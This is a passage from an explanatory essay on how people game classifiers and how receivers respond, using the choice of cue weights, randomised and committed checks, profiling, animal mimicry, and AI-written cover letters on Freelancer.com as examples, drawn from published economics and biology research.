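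The trick works when costs are what Hardt and colleagues call *separable*. In the simplest case, each set of features *x* has a price *g*(*x*), and moving from *x* to *y* costs

max{0, *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*)}.

The receiver then needs to find only one number, the cost threshold. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds it from labelled examples and comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for large problems.

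They also tried the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a link to malware may get past the filter, but her message no longer spreads the malware, so they modelled the cost of faking as the revenue she would lose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the cost model was partly wrong. They used real spam but only modelled how spammers would respond to the classifier. Björkegren and colleagues knew of no study before their own that had used such a rule on people who were actually trying to game it.

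Raising the bar forces a family with 160 books to buy another 90 that it doesn't want, and such burdens may fall unequally on different groups of honest people. The method also depends on everyone facing the same costs. If some families can get books for $1, they will buy up to 199, and the bar of 250 will admit any of them with 51 books or more. Raising it further to keep them out would also exclude families that the school wants but that pay full price.

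### Why differences in ability muddle a cue

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study what a receiver should do when some people are better at gaming than others. In their model, the cue that the receiver sees is

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*.

Here *η* is the person's *natural action*, what he would do if nobody were judging him, which is also what the receiver wants to know. The receiver gives the cue weight *β*. The person's *gaming ability*, *γ*, is how strongly he responds to that weight, and *m* is how easily people in general can manipulate the cue.

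If everyone had the same gaming ability *γ*, gaming would raise everyone's cue *x* by the same amount, and the receiver could subtract it without losing accuracy. But if gaming ability varies, a high *x* can come from a high *η* or a high *γ*, and the receiver can't tell which. Frankel and Kartik call this *muddled* information. Giving the cue more weight makes it more muddled, because the weight *β* multiplies the differences in *γ*.

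This creates a problem for anyone who sets weights by looking at data. Suppose that gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action and that *m*² times the variance of *γ* is 0.875 times the variance of *η*. If the receiver uses weight *β*, a regression on the resulting data will suggest a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.875*β*²). The average squared error, as a share of the variance of *η*, will be

(1 − *β*)² + 0.875*β*⁴.

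The first term is the error from giving the natural action too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. The table shows these errors for four weights close to those Frankel and Kartik use as an illustration.

| Weight in use | Weight that the resulting data suggest | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cue ignored) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

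A bank that collects data before anyone has a reason to game a cue will find that the best weight for the cue is 1. Once the bank uses that weight, people start gaming the cue, and it becomes almost useless. If the bank keeps adjusting, it may settle at 0.7, the best weight for the data it gets when it uses 0.7. But a weight of 0.6 is better. Because 0.7 is the best weight for the existing data, going slightly below it makes the bank's predictions on those data only a little worse. The lower weight also gives people less reason to game, which improves the data.

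Most of the improvement in this example comes from lowering the weight to 0.7. Lowering it further to 0.6 helps less and is hard to sustain. At 0.6, the bank's analysts will see that the data support a weight of 0.76 and will want to raise it, which would bring the gaming back. Competition adds pressure to raise it, since a bank that underuses its data may lose business to rivals that don't. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that a market may end up at the equivalent of 0.7 unless a government intervenes or the banks collude.

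The result changes if the ability to game a cue is correlated with the trait the receiver is looking for. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, an ordinary rule had a squared error of 24.6 before anyone gamed it. When the people the receiver wanted to favour were better at changing the cue, gaming reduced the error to 20.5, and a rule that anticipated and used the gaming reduced it to 10.4. When those people were worse at changing the cue, the ordinary rule's error rose to 80.1. The first case is like Spence's diplomas, which able people find easier to earn. A receiver should therefore find out who can change a cue easily, as well as how easily the average person can.

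### Fitting weights to behaviour after people respond

The Kenya experiment applied these ideas to many cues at once. An ordinary linear rule predicts someone's income, or some other property *y*, by adding up his behaviours with a weight on each. The weights minimise the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β* · *x*₀)²,

where *x*₀ is now the list of his normal behaviours, *β* is the list of weights and *α* is a constant. The robust rule minimises the average of

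(*y* − *α* − *β* · (*x*₀ + *C*ᵢ⁻¹*β*))²

instead. *C*ᵢ is a table of the costs that person *i* faces, and *C*ᵢ⁻¹*β* is the change he will make in response to the weights, like *β*/*c* for a single behaviour. The weights thus appear twice, once as the receiver's way of using the behaviour and once as the person's reason for changing it.

The researchers estimated normal behaviour from the control weeks and costs from the simple weeks. They used the spread of the differences between people's actual and predicted responses to represent gaming ability. Since the receiver doesn't know how good a new applicant is at gaming, the procedure averages the error over random draws from that spread. It then searches for the best weights on at most three behaviours, so that participants could read the rule on a small screen.

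For income, the ordinary rule added 0.66 cents to the payment for each call a participant made and 0.14 for each text he received, and subtracted 0.50 for each text he sent. The robust rule cut the weight on calls by about a fifth and the weight on sent texts by four fifths. It replaced received texts with texts sent or received in the evening, which are slightly harder to change.

### How the rules performed

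The error in the next table is the typical (root-mean-square) gap, in dollars, between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid given their real income or other characteristic. The predicted figures come from the researchers' model of how people respond, and the measured ones come from the complex weeks. The income predictions use the final version of each rule, which differs slightly from the one participants faced.

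| Target | Result | Ordinary rule, hidden | Ordinary rule, disclosed | Robust rule, hidden | Robust rule, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Predicted | 3.57 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.59 |
| Income | Measured | 3.55 | 3.68 | 3.53 | 3.48 |
| All targets | Predicted | 3.66 | 7.81 | 3.73 | 4.03 |
| All targets | Measured | 3.78 | 4.64 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

For income, the model predicts that the robust rule loses one cent of accuracy when people behave normally and saves 29 cents when they know the formula. When the formula was disclosed, the measured difference was 19 cents, but each figure came from fewer than 100 participant-weeks, and a difference that large could easily be chance (*p* = 0.495).

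The evidence is better for all the targets taken together, which included intelligence, marital status and number of friends. When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 51 cents (11%) lower than the ordinary rule's (*p* = 0.021). Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, compared with a 9.3% increase from replacing a hidden ordinary rule with a disclosed robust one.

The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. The researchers had registered their design in advance with the AEA RCT Registry, but they later added a requirement that the two rules for a target differ enough to be worth comparing. As they acknowledge, this favours targets for which gaming is a serious problem. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Some participants had earlier helped to reveal the costs of the behaviours in the rules they faced, but leaving them out gave similar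 results under disclosure (4.68 for the ordinary rule and 4.11 for the robust one).

The model also overestimated the average error of the ordinary rules, predicting $7.81 when the measured error was $4.64. Its predictions for the robust rules were much more accurate. The researchers conclude that their method works mainly by avoiding weights that lead to a lot of gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates.

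A designer might do nearly as well as the robust rule by leaving out the cheap cues. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in their model by restricting the ordinary rule to the more expensive half of the behaviours. For income, the predicted error under disclosure was $3.60, almost as good as the robust rule's $3.59. For intelligence, it was $4.99, no better than the unrestricted rule and slightly worse than the robust rule's $4.98. Leaving out cheap cues is therefore a reasonable first step if measuring costs is impractical, but it can discard useful information.

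### Secrecy, retraining and randomisation

Many organisations keep their rules secret instead, which worked well in the Kenya experiment. The ordinary rule, when hidden, had an error of $3.78, lower than the robust rule's $4.13 when disclosed. Participants who didn't know the formula were bad at guessing it. Across all the rules, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that the app rewarded, compared with 75.4% for participants who saw the formula. When the app offered money for looking like a high earner, those who had to guess seem to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what would have earned them more, although these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

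But those participants had little time to learn, and no more than $10 a week to gain. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying how a lender used phone data to approve loans. He used 30 SIM cards to generate different patterns of behaviour and worked out which ones led to approval. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Hardt and colleagues note more generally that a rule can leak, and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. Secrecy may also conflict with the law, since the European Union's data protection rules entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions.

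A mimic who can see who has been accepted doesn't need to work out the rule. She can copy everything about an accepted person, including features that don't affect the decision. This costs her more than faking only the cues that count, but she can save money by dropping one feature at a time and checking whether she is still accepted. The app in Nairobi didn't show participants which people it had classed as high earners, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a hidden rule would withstand this kind of copying.

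Organisations that keep their rule secret therefore usually *retrain* it too, collecting new data and fitting the rule again. But each new rule is the best response to how people behaved under the last one. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, half the people were ten times better at gaming than the other half. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded. Retraining reduced the error to 1,491, but it rose to 4,215 in the next round, and the rule kept alternating between two sets of cues. The robust rule had an error of about 7 from the start.

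The researchers chose this example to show how badly retraining can go. When each round used the data from all earlier rounds, the swings died down and the error eventually settled at 7.2, slightly above the robust rule's 6.9. In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse again. For intelligence, it ended up worse than a rule that was never retrained. Retraining can work, but the organisation makes bad decisions in every round while it waits for new data. This may be tolerable for a spam filter that gets feedback within hours, but it is much less so for a lender that waits months to see who repays.

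*Randomisation* discourages gaming by removing the sharp line between acceptance and rejection. Frankel and Kartik cite Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, who argued in 2019 that random decisions can improve accuracy and also reduce what people spend on gaming. Suppose that acceptance is worth 10 and that each point on a score costs 1 to fake. If the receiver accepts everyone with at least 50 points, anyone with between 40 and 50 has a reason to cheat. If the chance of acceptance instead rises steadily from zero at 40 points to certainty at 60, each extra point raises it by five percentage points. That increase is worth only 0.5, less than the cost of faking the point, so nobody gains by cheating.

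The scheme gets this honesty by leaving many cases to luck. An honest sender with 50 points gets in only half the time. The scheme also fails if people can easily try again. A mimic with 45 points has a one-in-four chance, so if she can open new accounts for free, she will get in after about four attempts on average without faking anything.

Being vague about the rule has a similar weakness. Björkegren and colleagues note that uncertainty discourages gaming if people dislike risk. A family applying for a loan may dislike risk, but someone who runs a thousand fake accounts can ignore the risk to any one of them and care only about the average result.

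### Cheaper ways to estimate costs

Few organisations can pay 1,500 people to change their habits for months, so Björkegren and colleagues tested whether less data would have been enough. They re-estimated the costs using one randomly chosen paid week per person, and the average over many such draws hardly differed from the full estimates. Individual draws were much noisier, so a lender that sees each applicant once would need many applicants. It would also have to vary its rule at random among them, knowingly making some worse decisions.

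The researchers also described the payments to 13 experts and 158 online workers, most of whom had never been to Kenya, and asked how much a typical person would change each behaviour. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. Respondents correctly thought that sending texts would be among the easiest behaviours to change, but they also thought that receiving texts would be among the hardest, when it was almost the easiest. They badly underestimated how much the costs differed between behaviours. For seven behaviours that appeared in the income and intelligence rules, the highest measured cost was about a hundred times the lowest, while the highest cost from the survey was only about one and a half times the lowest.

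Even so, these guesses helped with predicting income. A robust income rule based on the survey had a predicted error of $3.64 under disclosure, which closed about four fifths of the gap between the ordinary rule ($3.88) and the fully measured rule ($3.59). For intelligence, the survey made almost no difference. One online worker also described a trick that a designer might have missed. He wrote that if the app paid by the second for calls, he would ring a friend and leave the line open all day. Asking people how they would cheat may be at least as useful as asking how much they would cheat.

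### Prices from the market in fake accounts

If mimics buy their cues, a designer can look up the price. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that market prices could sometimes replace an experiment and would help a designer predict how much more people will game a rule if, for example, calls become cheaper. Frankel and Kartik mention sellers on Amazon who pay for fake reviews. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in 2025, tracks what vendors charge to get fake accounts through the text-message verification that many platforms require.

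Comparing the prices of accounts that differ in only one cue can show how much that cue costs to fake. In an invented example, a new account costs $0.30, the same account with a verified phone number costs $0.50, and a five-year-old account with a verified number costs $4. The phone number adds $0.20 to a mimic's costs, and the five years add $3.50. A platform that has been giving both cues the same weight should rely much more on age, provided that age also distinguishes honest users from mimics. But most new users are honest too, and they can't get a five-year-old account without buying one, as a mimic would.

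Market prices have an advantage over the costs measured in Nairobi because they come from people who fake cues for a living. Sending 200 texts may be tiresome for an ordinary phone owner but easy for a business with racks of phones. A market also reduces differences in gaming ability, since someone with no technical skill can buy the same account as an expert. People then differ mainly in how much they can spend and what acceptance is worth to them.

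These prices can be misleading, however. A seller may be offering stolen accounts, which will become scarce if platforms improve their security, or accounts that stop working a day later. The price per account may also rise sharply for a buyer who wants ten thousand at once. A $4 price will deter a spammer who expects to earn $1 from the account, but not a fraudster who hopes to steal $5,000.

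## Estimating how many will imitate and how often to check

How many people will buy a fake account depends on both its price and how often the platform investigates, which in turn depends on how many fakes the platform expects. Shops that sell alcohol have the same circular problem. If staff examine every ID carefully, teenagers stop bringing fake ones. The staff then have little reason to look carefully, and fake IDs become worth trying again.

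James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, models this loop in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*. He compares it to poker, where bluffing is profitable only if opponents rarely call, and calling is profitable only if players often bluff. A designer can use the model to estimate how many people will imitate a cue, how often to check and how many mimics will pass anyway.

### The game

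The players are a receiver and a person drawn at random from the population. Honest senders, who have the hidden property, always show the cue, at no cost. Potential mimics, who lack the property, decide whether to fake the cue. The receiver sees only that a person shows the cue, which makes that person a *claimant*, and either accepts the claimant at once or first runs a check, which has a cost.

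| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Share of the population who are potential mimics (the base rate) | 20% |
| *d* | Cost of a check | 1 |
| *l* | Receiver's loss from accepting a mimic | 20 |
| *p* | Chance that a mimic passes a check | 0.2 |
| *v* | Value of acceptance to a mimic | 10 |
| *c* | Penalty for a mimic who fails a check | 5 |
| *e* | Cost to a mimic of producing the cue | Spread evenly from 0 to 20 |

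The cost *e* excludes the penalty, which is a separate term in the model. *e* varies among potential mimics. A quarter of them could produce the cue for 5 or less, and half for 10 or less.

If a share *s* of claimants are mimics, accepting everyone without a check costs the receiver *sl* per claimant on average. Checking everyone costs *d*, plus *spl* for the mimics who get through anyway. Checking therefore pays when

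*s* > *d* / (*l*(1 − *p*)).

In the example, this suspicion level is 1 / (20 × 0.8), or 6.25%.

The receiver checks nobody if mimics would stay below that level even without checks, which here requires potential mimics to make up less than about 12% of the population. It checks everybody if mimics would exceed that level even when certain to be checked. Otherwise, it checks only some claimants.

The example falls into this middle range. With no checks, half of the potential mimics would try, and they would make up 11% of claimants, enough to make checking worthwhile. But if the receiver checked everybody, a mimic's expected payoff would be 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, even before subtracting the cost of the cue, so nobody would try and the checks would be wasted. In the only stable outcome, mimics make up 6.25% of claimants, and the receiver does equally well whether or not it checks.

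Of every 100 people, 80 are honest claimants and 20 are potential mimics. Mimics will make up 6.25% of claimants if about 5.3 of the 20, or 27%, imitate the cue. They will be the ones with the lowest cost of producing it, up to a cost of about 5.3.

The check rate has to leave a person with that cost undecided. A check catches her with probability 0.8. If it does, she loses the acceptance worth 10 and pays the penalty of 5, so a certain check would take 12 off her average gain. If the receiver checks a share *g* of claimants, her gain before paying for the cue is 10 − 12*g*, which equals 5.3 when *g* is 39%. In general,

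*g* = (*v* − *e*\*) / ((1 − *p*)(*v* + *c*)),

where *e*\* is the highest cost at which imitation is still worth trying. Mimics pass 69% of the time, because 61% of them face no check and a fifth of the others survive one. The receiver loses 1.25 per claimant on average, counting both missed mimics and the cost of checks.

### Cheap cues and poor checks

The next table shows what happens if the cue becomes ten times cheaper to produce, and then if mimics also get better at passing checks.

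| Cost of producing the cue | Chance that a mimic passes a check | Potential mimics who try | Claimants the receiver checks | Mimics who pass | Receiver's loss per claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 20% | 27% | 39% | 69% | 1.25 |
| 0 to 2 | 20% | 27% | 79% | 37% | 1.25 |
| 0 to 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4 |

When the cue becomes easier to imitate, the receiver doubles its checking, which prevents a large increase in mimics. Mimics pass less often than before, and the receiver loses no more per claimant. But honest senders are worse off, because about four in five now face a check, up from two in five. The model's losses don't include this burden.

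The receiver must also be able to double its checks. If it has only enough staff to keep checking 39% of claimants, every potential mimic will try, and the receiver's loss will rise to about 3.1.

Poor checks do more damage. If mimics can pass half the checks, all of them will try, even though the receiver checks everyone. Once they can pass more than three quarters, a check costs more than it saves, so the receiver stops checking and accepts everyone. A cue that is costly to imitate would limit the damage. If that cost ranged from 0 to 20 across potential mimics and they could pass 90% of checks, only half of them would try, and the receiver would lose about 2.2 per claimant.

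Checking therefore becomes more of a burden when cues are easy to imitate, and the system collapses if mimics can also pass the checks. The same tool can cause both problems. A language model that writes someone's application can also answer the questions in a text interview, which makes the interview a poor check.

### Stakes and penalties

As long as the receiver checks only some claimants, the number of mimics depends on what the receiver stands to lose, and not on what mimics stand to gain. These variations on the original example each change one number:

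- If a missed mimic costs the receiver 40 instead of 20, the share of potential mimics who try falls from 27% to 13%.
- If acceptance is worth 20 to a mimic instead of 10, 27% still try, but the receiver checks 73% of claimants instead of 39%.
- If the penalty is 25 instead of 5, 27% still try. The receiver checks only 17% of claimants, and 87% of mimics pass.
- If potential mimics make up 40% of the population instead of 20%, only 10% of them try. There are fewer mimics in total, because the receiver checks more.

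The result for penalties is hard to believe. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested a similar prediction on 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half could pay 5 points to inspect a possible thief and earn 10 for catching one. A thief gained 5 points per theft, and the penalty was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others.

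In theory, raising the penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left people stealing half the time. In fact, the higher penalty reduced both theft and inspection, but inspection fell less than predicted. Inspectors kept checking more than they needed to, which made theft less attractive. A designer can therefore expect harsher penalties to deter some mimics, at least until inspectors check less often.

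### What the receiver needs to know

Fearon also assumes that both sides know the odds, but in his simulations they learn them by trial and error. The receiver checks more after finding too many mimics and less after finding too few, while potential mimics respond to the previous period's check rate. Small adjustments soon lead to the predicted outcome, but large ones overshoot and make the rates of checking and mimicry oscillate.

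The receiver can decide whether to check more without knowing how good its checks are. Multiplying both sides of the earlier condition by (1 − *p*) shows that checking is worthwhile when the share of checks that catch a mimic is above *d*/*l*, which is 5% in the example. A receiver that checks claimants at random can calculate this share from its own records.

The receiver can't count the mimics who pass, since a successful mimic usually leaves no trace. If 5% of checks catch someone and the receiver believes its checks catch 80% of mimics, it will conclude that 6.25% of claimants are mimics. If the checks catch only 40%, the true figure is 12.5%, and the receiver is losing twice as much as it thinks. Fearon expects an overconfident receiver to check too little. Basing the frequency of checks on the hit rate avoids that mistake, but a receiver that underestimates its losses will still see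 little reason to improve its checks.

Some receivers check far less often than one would expect from the model. Fearon puts the audit rate for American tax returns at about one in 130. In the model, that rate would make sense only if taxpayers thought getting caught cost about 130 times what they could gain by cheating. He suspects Congress keeps audits rare because voters dislike them.

### Promising to check

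A receiver can do better by committing to checks before anyone decides whether to imitate. In the example, promising to check everybody deters every mimic and lowers the receiver's loss per claimant from 1.25 to 1, all of it from checking. Promising to check five claimants in six would be just enough to deter everyone, and would lower the loss to about 0.83.

The promise to keep checking is hard to honor once the mimics have gone, because every check then looks like a waste of money. This is why it is often written into law, as with the requirement that American airports screen all passengers. Fearon suggests that a shop's policy of checking everyone's ID works similarly, and also spares the clerk from implying that a particular customer is lying.

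*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds checks that the receiver commits to in advance to the kind of model in the previous section, where the receiver could only change the weights on its cues. In the paper's example, a loan applicant can qualify by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by inventing assets, at a cost of 0.2. If the lender detects the lie, the applicant ends up 2 worse off than if the lie had succeeded. With a 5% chance of detection, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. At 40%, lying costs 1, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Checks can therefore make a cue worth using even when it is easy to fake.

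A detection rate of 20% would have been just enough to make lying cost as much as the credential. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that a receiver should stop at roughly that point because real checks, unlike those in Fearon's model, sometimes accuse honest people. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone will prefer frequent checks with mild ones. If potential mimics differ in how much they have to lose, it may be best to deter most of them and tolerate the rest, so some remaining mimicry doesn't mean the checks have failed.

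### Snakes, butterflies and weeds

Researchers can also use animals to test the idea that a cue loses its value as mimics become more common. In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless species gains protection by resembling a dangerous one. The scarlet kingsnake, for example, has coloured rings like those of the venomous coral snake. The predator is the receiver, and "accepting" the snake as dangerous means leaving it alone. Attacking the snake is a way to check whether it is dangerous, but it could kill the predator.

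UT Austin's *snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes an experiment by David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig. They put out about 1,200 plasticine snakes at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, only some of which had coral snakes, and later looked for tooth marks. Some replicas had rings, and others were striped or plain brown for comparison. Attacks on the ringed replicas increased gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes become rare. Wong's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics* puts attacks on ringed replicas at about 50% in central North Carolina, which has no coral snakes, and about 6% further south.

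This shows that the rings protect a snake only where predators have reason to fear them, but Fearon's model is about the ratio of mimics to honest senders. Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, compared two sites where this ratio differed. They put out 500 paper replicas of a butterfly thought to be toxic and 500 of its harmless mimic at each site.

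| Site | Toxic butterflies recorded for each mimic | Attacks on toxic replicas | Attacks on mimic replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 84 | 10 | 9 |
| Costa Rica | 1.6 | 30 | 56 |

Birds treated the mimic and the supposedly toxic species it resembles alike where mimics were rare, and attacked the mimic nearly twice as often where it was common. The result fits the theory, but the two sites may also have differed in other ways, including their birds, and nobody had confirmed that the "toxic" species was toxic. The Ecuadorian ratio is also based on a single recorded mimic.

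*Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) gives further support from an 18-year survey of one population of harmless sea snakes in New Caledonia. Each of the snakes' three colour forms gained more new members in years when it was unusually rare and fewer when it was unusually common.

The proportion of mimics at which protection fails varies. Finkbeiner and colleagues saw it fail when mimics were 38% of the two species combined, while an older experiment with caged starlings found some protection at 60%. Smaldino (2024) notes in *Signaling* that deception can last if being fooled occasionally does not do too much harm. A predator that mistakes a kingsnake for a coral snake loses a meal, but the opposite mistake may kill it, so avoiding both can be worthwhile even when many of the snakes are harmless.

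Mimics also survive where they would be expected to die out because the species they resemble is absent. In *Mimics without models*, Pfennig and Mullen (2010) examined twelve pairs of North American butterflies and snakes and found that in ten, the mimic's range extended beyond that of the species it resembles. About 60% of the scarlet kingsnake's range has no coral snakes. Some predators there may avoid bright rings by instinct or migrate from places with coral snakes, and kingsnakes keep spreading from areas where the rings do protect them. A predicted outcome may therefore take a long time to arrive, or never arrive.

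Checking can also improve the mimics, as happened with a weed in Asian rice paddies. Farmers traditionally weeded by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, a form of barnyard grass that resembles rice emerged in the Yangtze basin about 1,000 years ago. It grows upright and has green stems, unlike ordinary barnyard grass, which sprawls and usually has red ones. Zhejiang University, whose researchers led the work and sequenced the genomes of 328 plants, says the resemblance is strongest in seedlings, which farmers find hard to tell from rice.

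In Fearon's model, the chance of passing a check is fixed, but weeding raised the rice mimic's chance over generations by removing the plants that failed. The mimic never became widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States. Kenneth Olsen, who co-wrote the study, speculates that this is because American farmers rely on machines, so a weed gains less by looking like rice to people.

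People can change their behavior in ways that barnyard grass can't. The grass population changes only as some plants die and others reproduce, whereas a person can start imitating a cue within an afternoon, copy a method that worked for someone else, or give up because a receiver has announced more checks. People can also learn from being caught. A plant that a farmer pulls up leaves no more seeds, but a fraudster who loses an account can open another and avoid the mistake that gave her away. Checks may therefore lose their value much faster against people than they did against weeds in the paddies.

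### Whom to check

So far, every claimant has looked the same to the receiver, but in practice some look more suspicious than others. The receiver could use all its checks on those. American airports did something similar from 1999, when a computer system began choosing passengers for closer inspection by comparing them with a profile. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that this was less secure than choosing at random, because people can find out from experience whether a fixed profile selects them, and a group can then rely on members the profile misses. Under random selection, nobody can be certain of avoiding a check.

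Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, reply that learning about the profile can also discourage an attacker, who may give up if he discovers that it selects him. In one of their invented examples, the chance of a successful attack is 41% if the attacker doesn't test the system first and 32% if he does. They also criticise supporters of profiling for ignoring what happens after selection, since selecting the right person achieves little if the closer inspection misses what he is carrying. Their model suggests that improving the basic inspection of every passenger may help more than improving the profile.

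*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies agencies that give a benefit to everyone whose score passes a threshold, when part of the score comes from applicants' own claims. An agency that can make only a limited number of checks minimizes the incentive to lie by choosing at random, with equal probability, among all the successful applicants who could have gained by lying. It can skip anyone whose official records already guarantee a passing score, and should always check a claim that can't be true. If it checked one kind of plausible lie less often than another, applicants would switch to that lie. The result assumes that all lies are equally easy to tell, which is reasonable for answers on a form but not for cues that differ in how hard they are to fake.

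Checking people in proportion to how suspicious they are is a mistake even when nobody adapts. Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* considers a search for one dishonest person by a receiver that keeps no record of whom it has cleared. If person *i* is the culprit with probability *π*ᵢ and each check falls on him with probability *q*ᵢ, the average number of checks needed is the sum of *π*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ over everyone. This is smallest when *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *π*ᵢ. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* gives the example of someone nine times as likely to be a terrorist, whom this rule would select three times as often.

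Suppose one of 1,000 people is the culprit, and each of 100 suspicious people is nine times as likely to be the culprit as each of the other 900. Random checks take 1,000 attempts on average to find the culprit. Checks in proportion to suspicion also take 1,000, because they keep returning to the same innocent people. The square-root rule, which checks people in proportion to the square root of their likelihood of being the culprit, takes 800. A receiver that keeps records can check each person only once, starting with the most suspicious, which takes about 300.

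Press's calculation assumes that the receiver's suspicions are and will stay accurate, but mimics try to avoid suspicion. Making some checks at random helps the receiver notice when they succeed. If a platform investigates only the accounts that its profile flags, its hit rate can stay high while growing numbers of mimics go unflagged. Random checks of unflagged accounts would reveal these mimics and show whether the hit rate among unflagged accounts had risen above *d*/*l*, the point at which checking more of them becomes worthwhile.

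## Testing how far accuracy falls once imitation pays

Random checks can reveal that mimics are getting through, but only after a receiver has started to rely on a cue. It is better to find out beforehand how well the cue will work when people copy it.

Suppose 900 honest and 100 dishonest people apply for something, and the receiver accepts everyone who shows a certain cue. At first, 90% of the honest applicants show it, and 5% of the dishonest ones happen to show it too. Then some of the other 95 dishonest applicants start to copy it.

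| Share of the other 95 who copy the cue | Honest people accepted | Dishonest people accepted | Likelihood ratio | Dishonest share of those accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 5 | 18 | 0.6% | 90.5% |
| 30% | 810 | 33.5 | 2.7 | 4.0% | 87.7% |
| 80% | 810 | 81 | 1.1 | 9.1% | 82.9% |

If the receiver accepted everybody, 10% of those accepted would be dishonest, so a cue that most dishonest people copy is hardly better than no cue. The cue loses much of its value early, with the likelihood ratio dropping from 18 to 2.7 when fewer than a third of the remaining dishonest applicants copy it.

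Accuracy, shown in the last column, is a poor guide to the effect of imitation. Nine applicants in ten are honest, so a receiver who accepted everybody would be right 90% of the time, almost as often as one who used the cue at its best. The fall in accuracy from 90.5% to 87.7% looks small, even though the receiver now accepts nearly seven times as many dishonest applicants.

If a developer collects 1,000 cases before the copying starts, trains on 800 and tests on the other 200, the measured likelihood ratio will be about 18. Collecting a million cases would only make the developer more confident of the same number, because the training and test cases would still both come from the conditions in the first row of the table, while the classifier will have to work under those in the second or third.

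Records from after the launch can be even more misleading if the receiver checks only the people who lack the cue. When 30% copy it, 33.5 dishonest people get in, the receiver records them as honest, and the cue looks perfect.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best evidence of what happens to a real cue comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers submit bids with brief cover letters. According to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they need a quick way to tell good workers from bad ones. The hidden property is ability, and the "mimics" are mostly ordinary people who want work.

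In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score cover letters from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one engaged with the specific job. A letter almost identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers valued tailored letters highly. A letter one standard deviation better than another improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring helped employers identify able workers, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. This was true even though workers spent only about a minute and a half on an application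 on average.

In April 2023 the site added a tool that wrote a tailored letter with one click. Letters written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Among letters written with the tool, those that took workers longer scored lower.

Between late March and July 2024, a letter one standard deviation better was worth only as much to employers as a $14.85 lower bid. Better letters had also stopped predicting good work. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on a hired worker's letter was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of a five-star job. Afterwards the estimate was almost exactly zero, and its margin of error rules out an increase of more than about half a percentage point. The time workers spent still predicted success about as well as before, but employers couldn't see it. Employers seem to have kept paying for tailoring, though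 less than before, more than a year after it became uninformative.

These figures cover only people who were hired, and someone hired despite a poor letter probably had other merits. That would weaken the link between letters and results, but it would have done that before ChatGPT too.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated hiring with letters that carried no information. Workers in the top fifth by ability got hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little except price to judge by. Nobody has observed these shifts on the real site. The simulation uses data from before ChatGPT and removes all of the letters' value, to separate the effect of losing that cue from everything else that language models changed.

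In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million bids on web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by the overlap in important words between the letter and the job description. In the paper's November 2026 revision, the link between tailoring and a callback (a private chat with the employer) weakened by 52% after the launch. The link between tailoring and getting the job disappeared.

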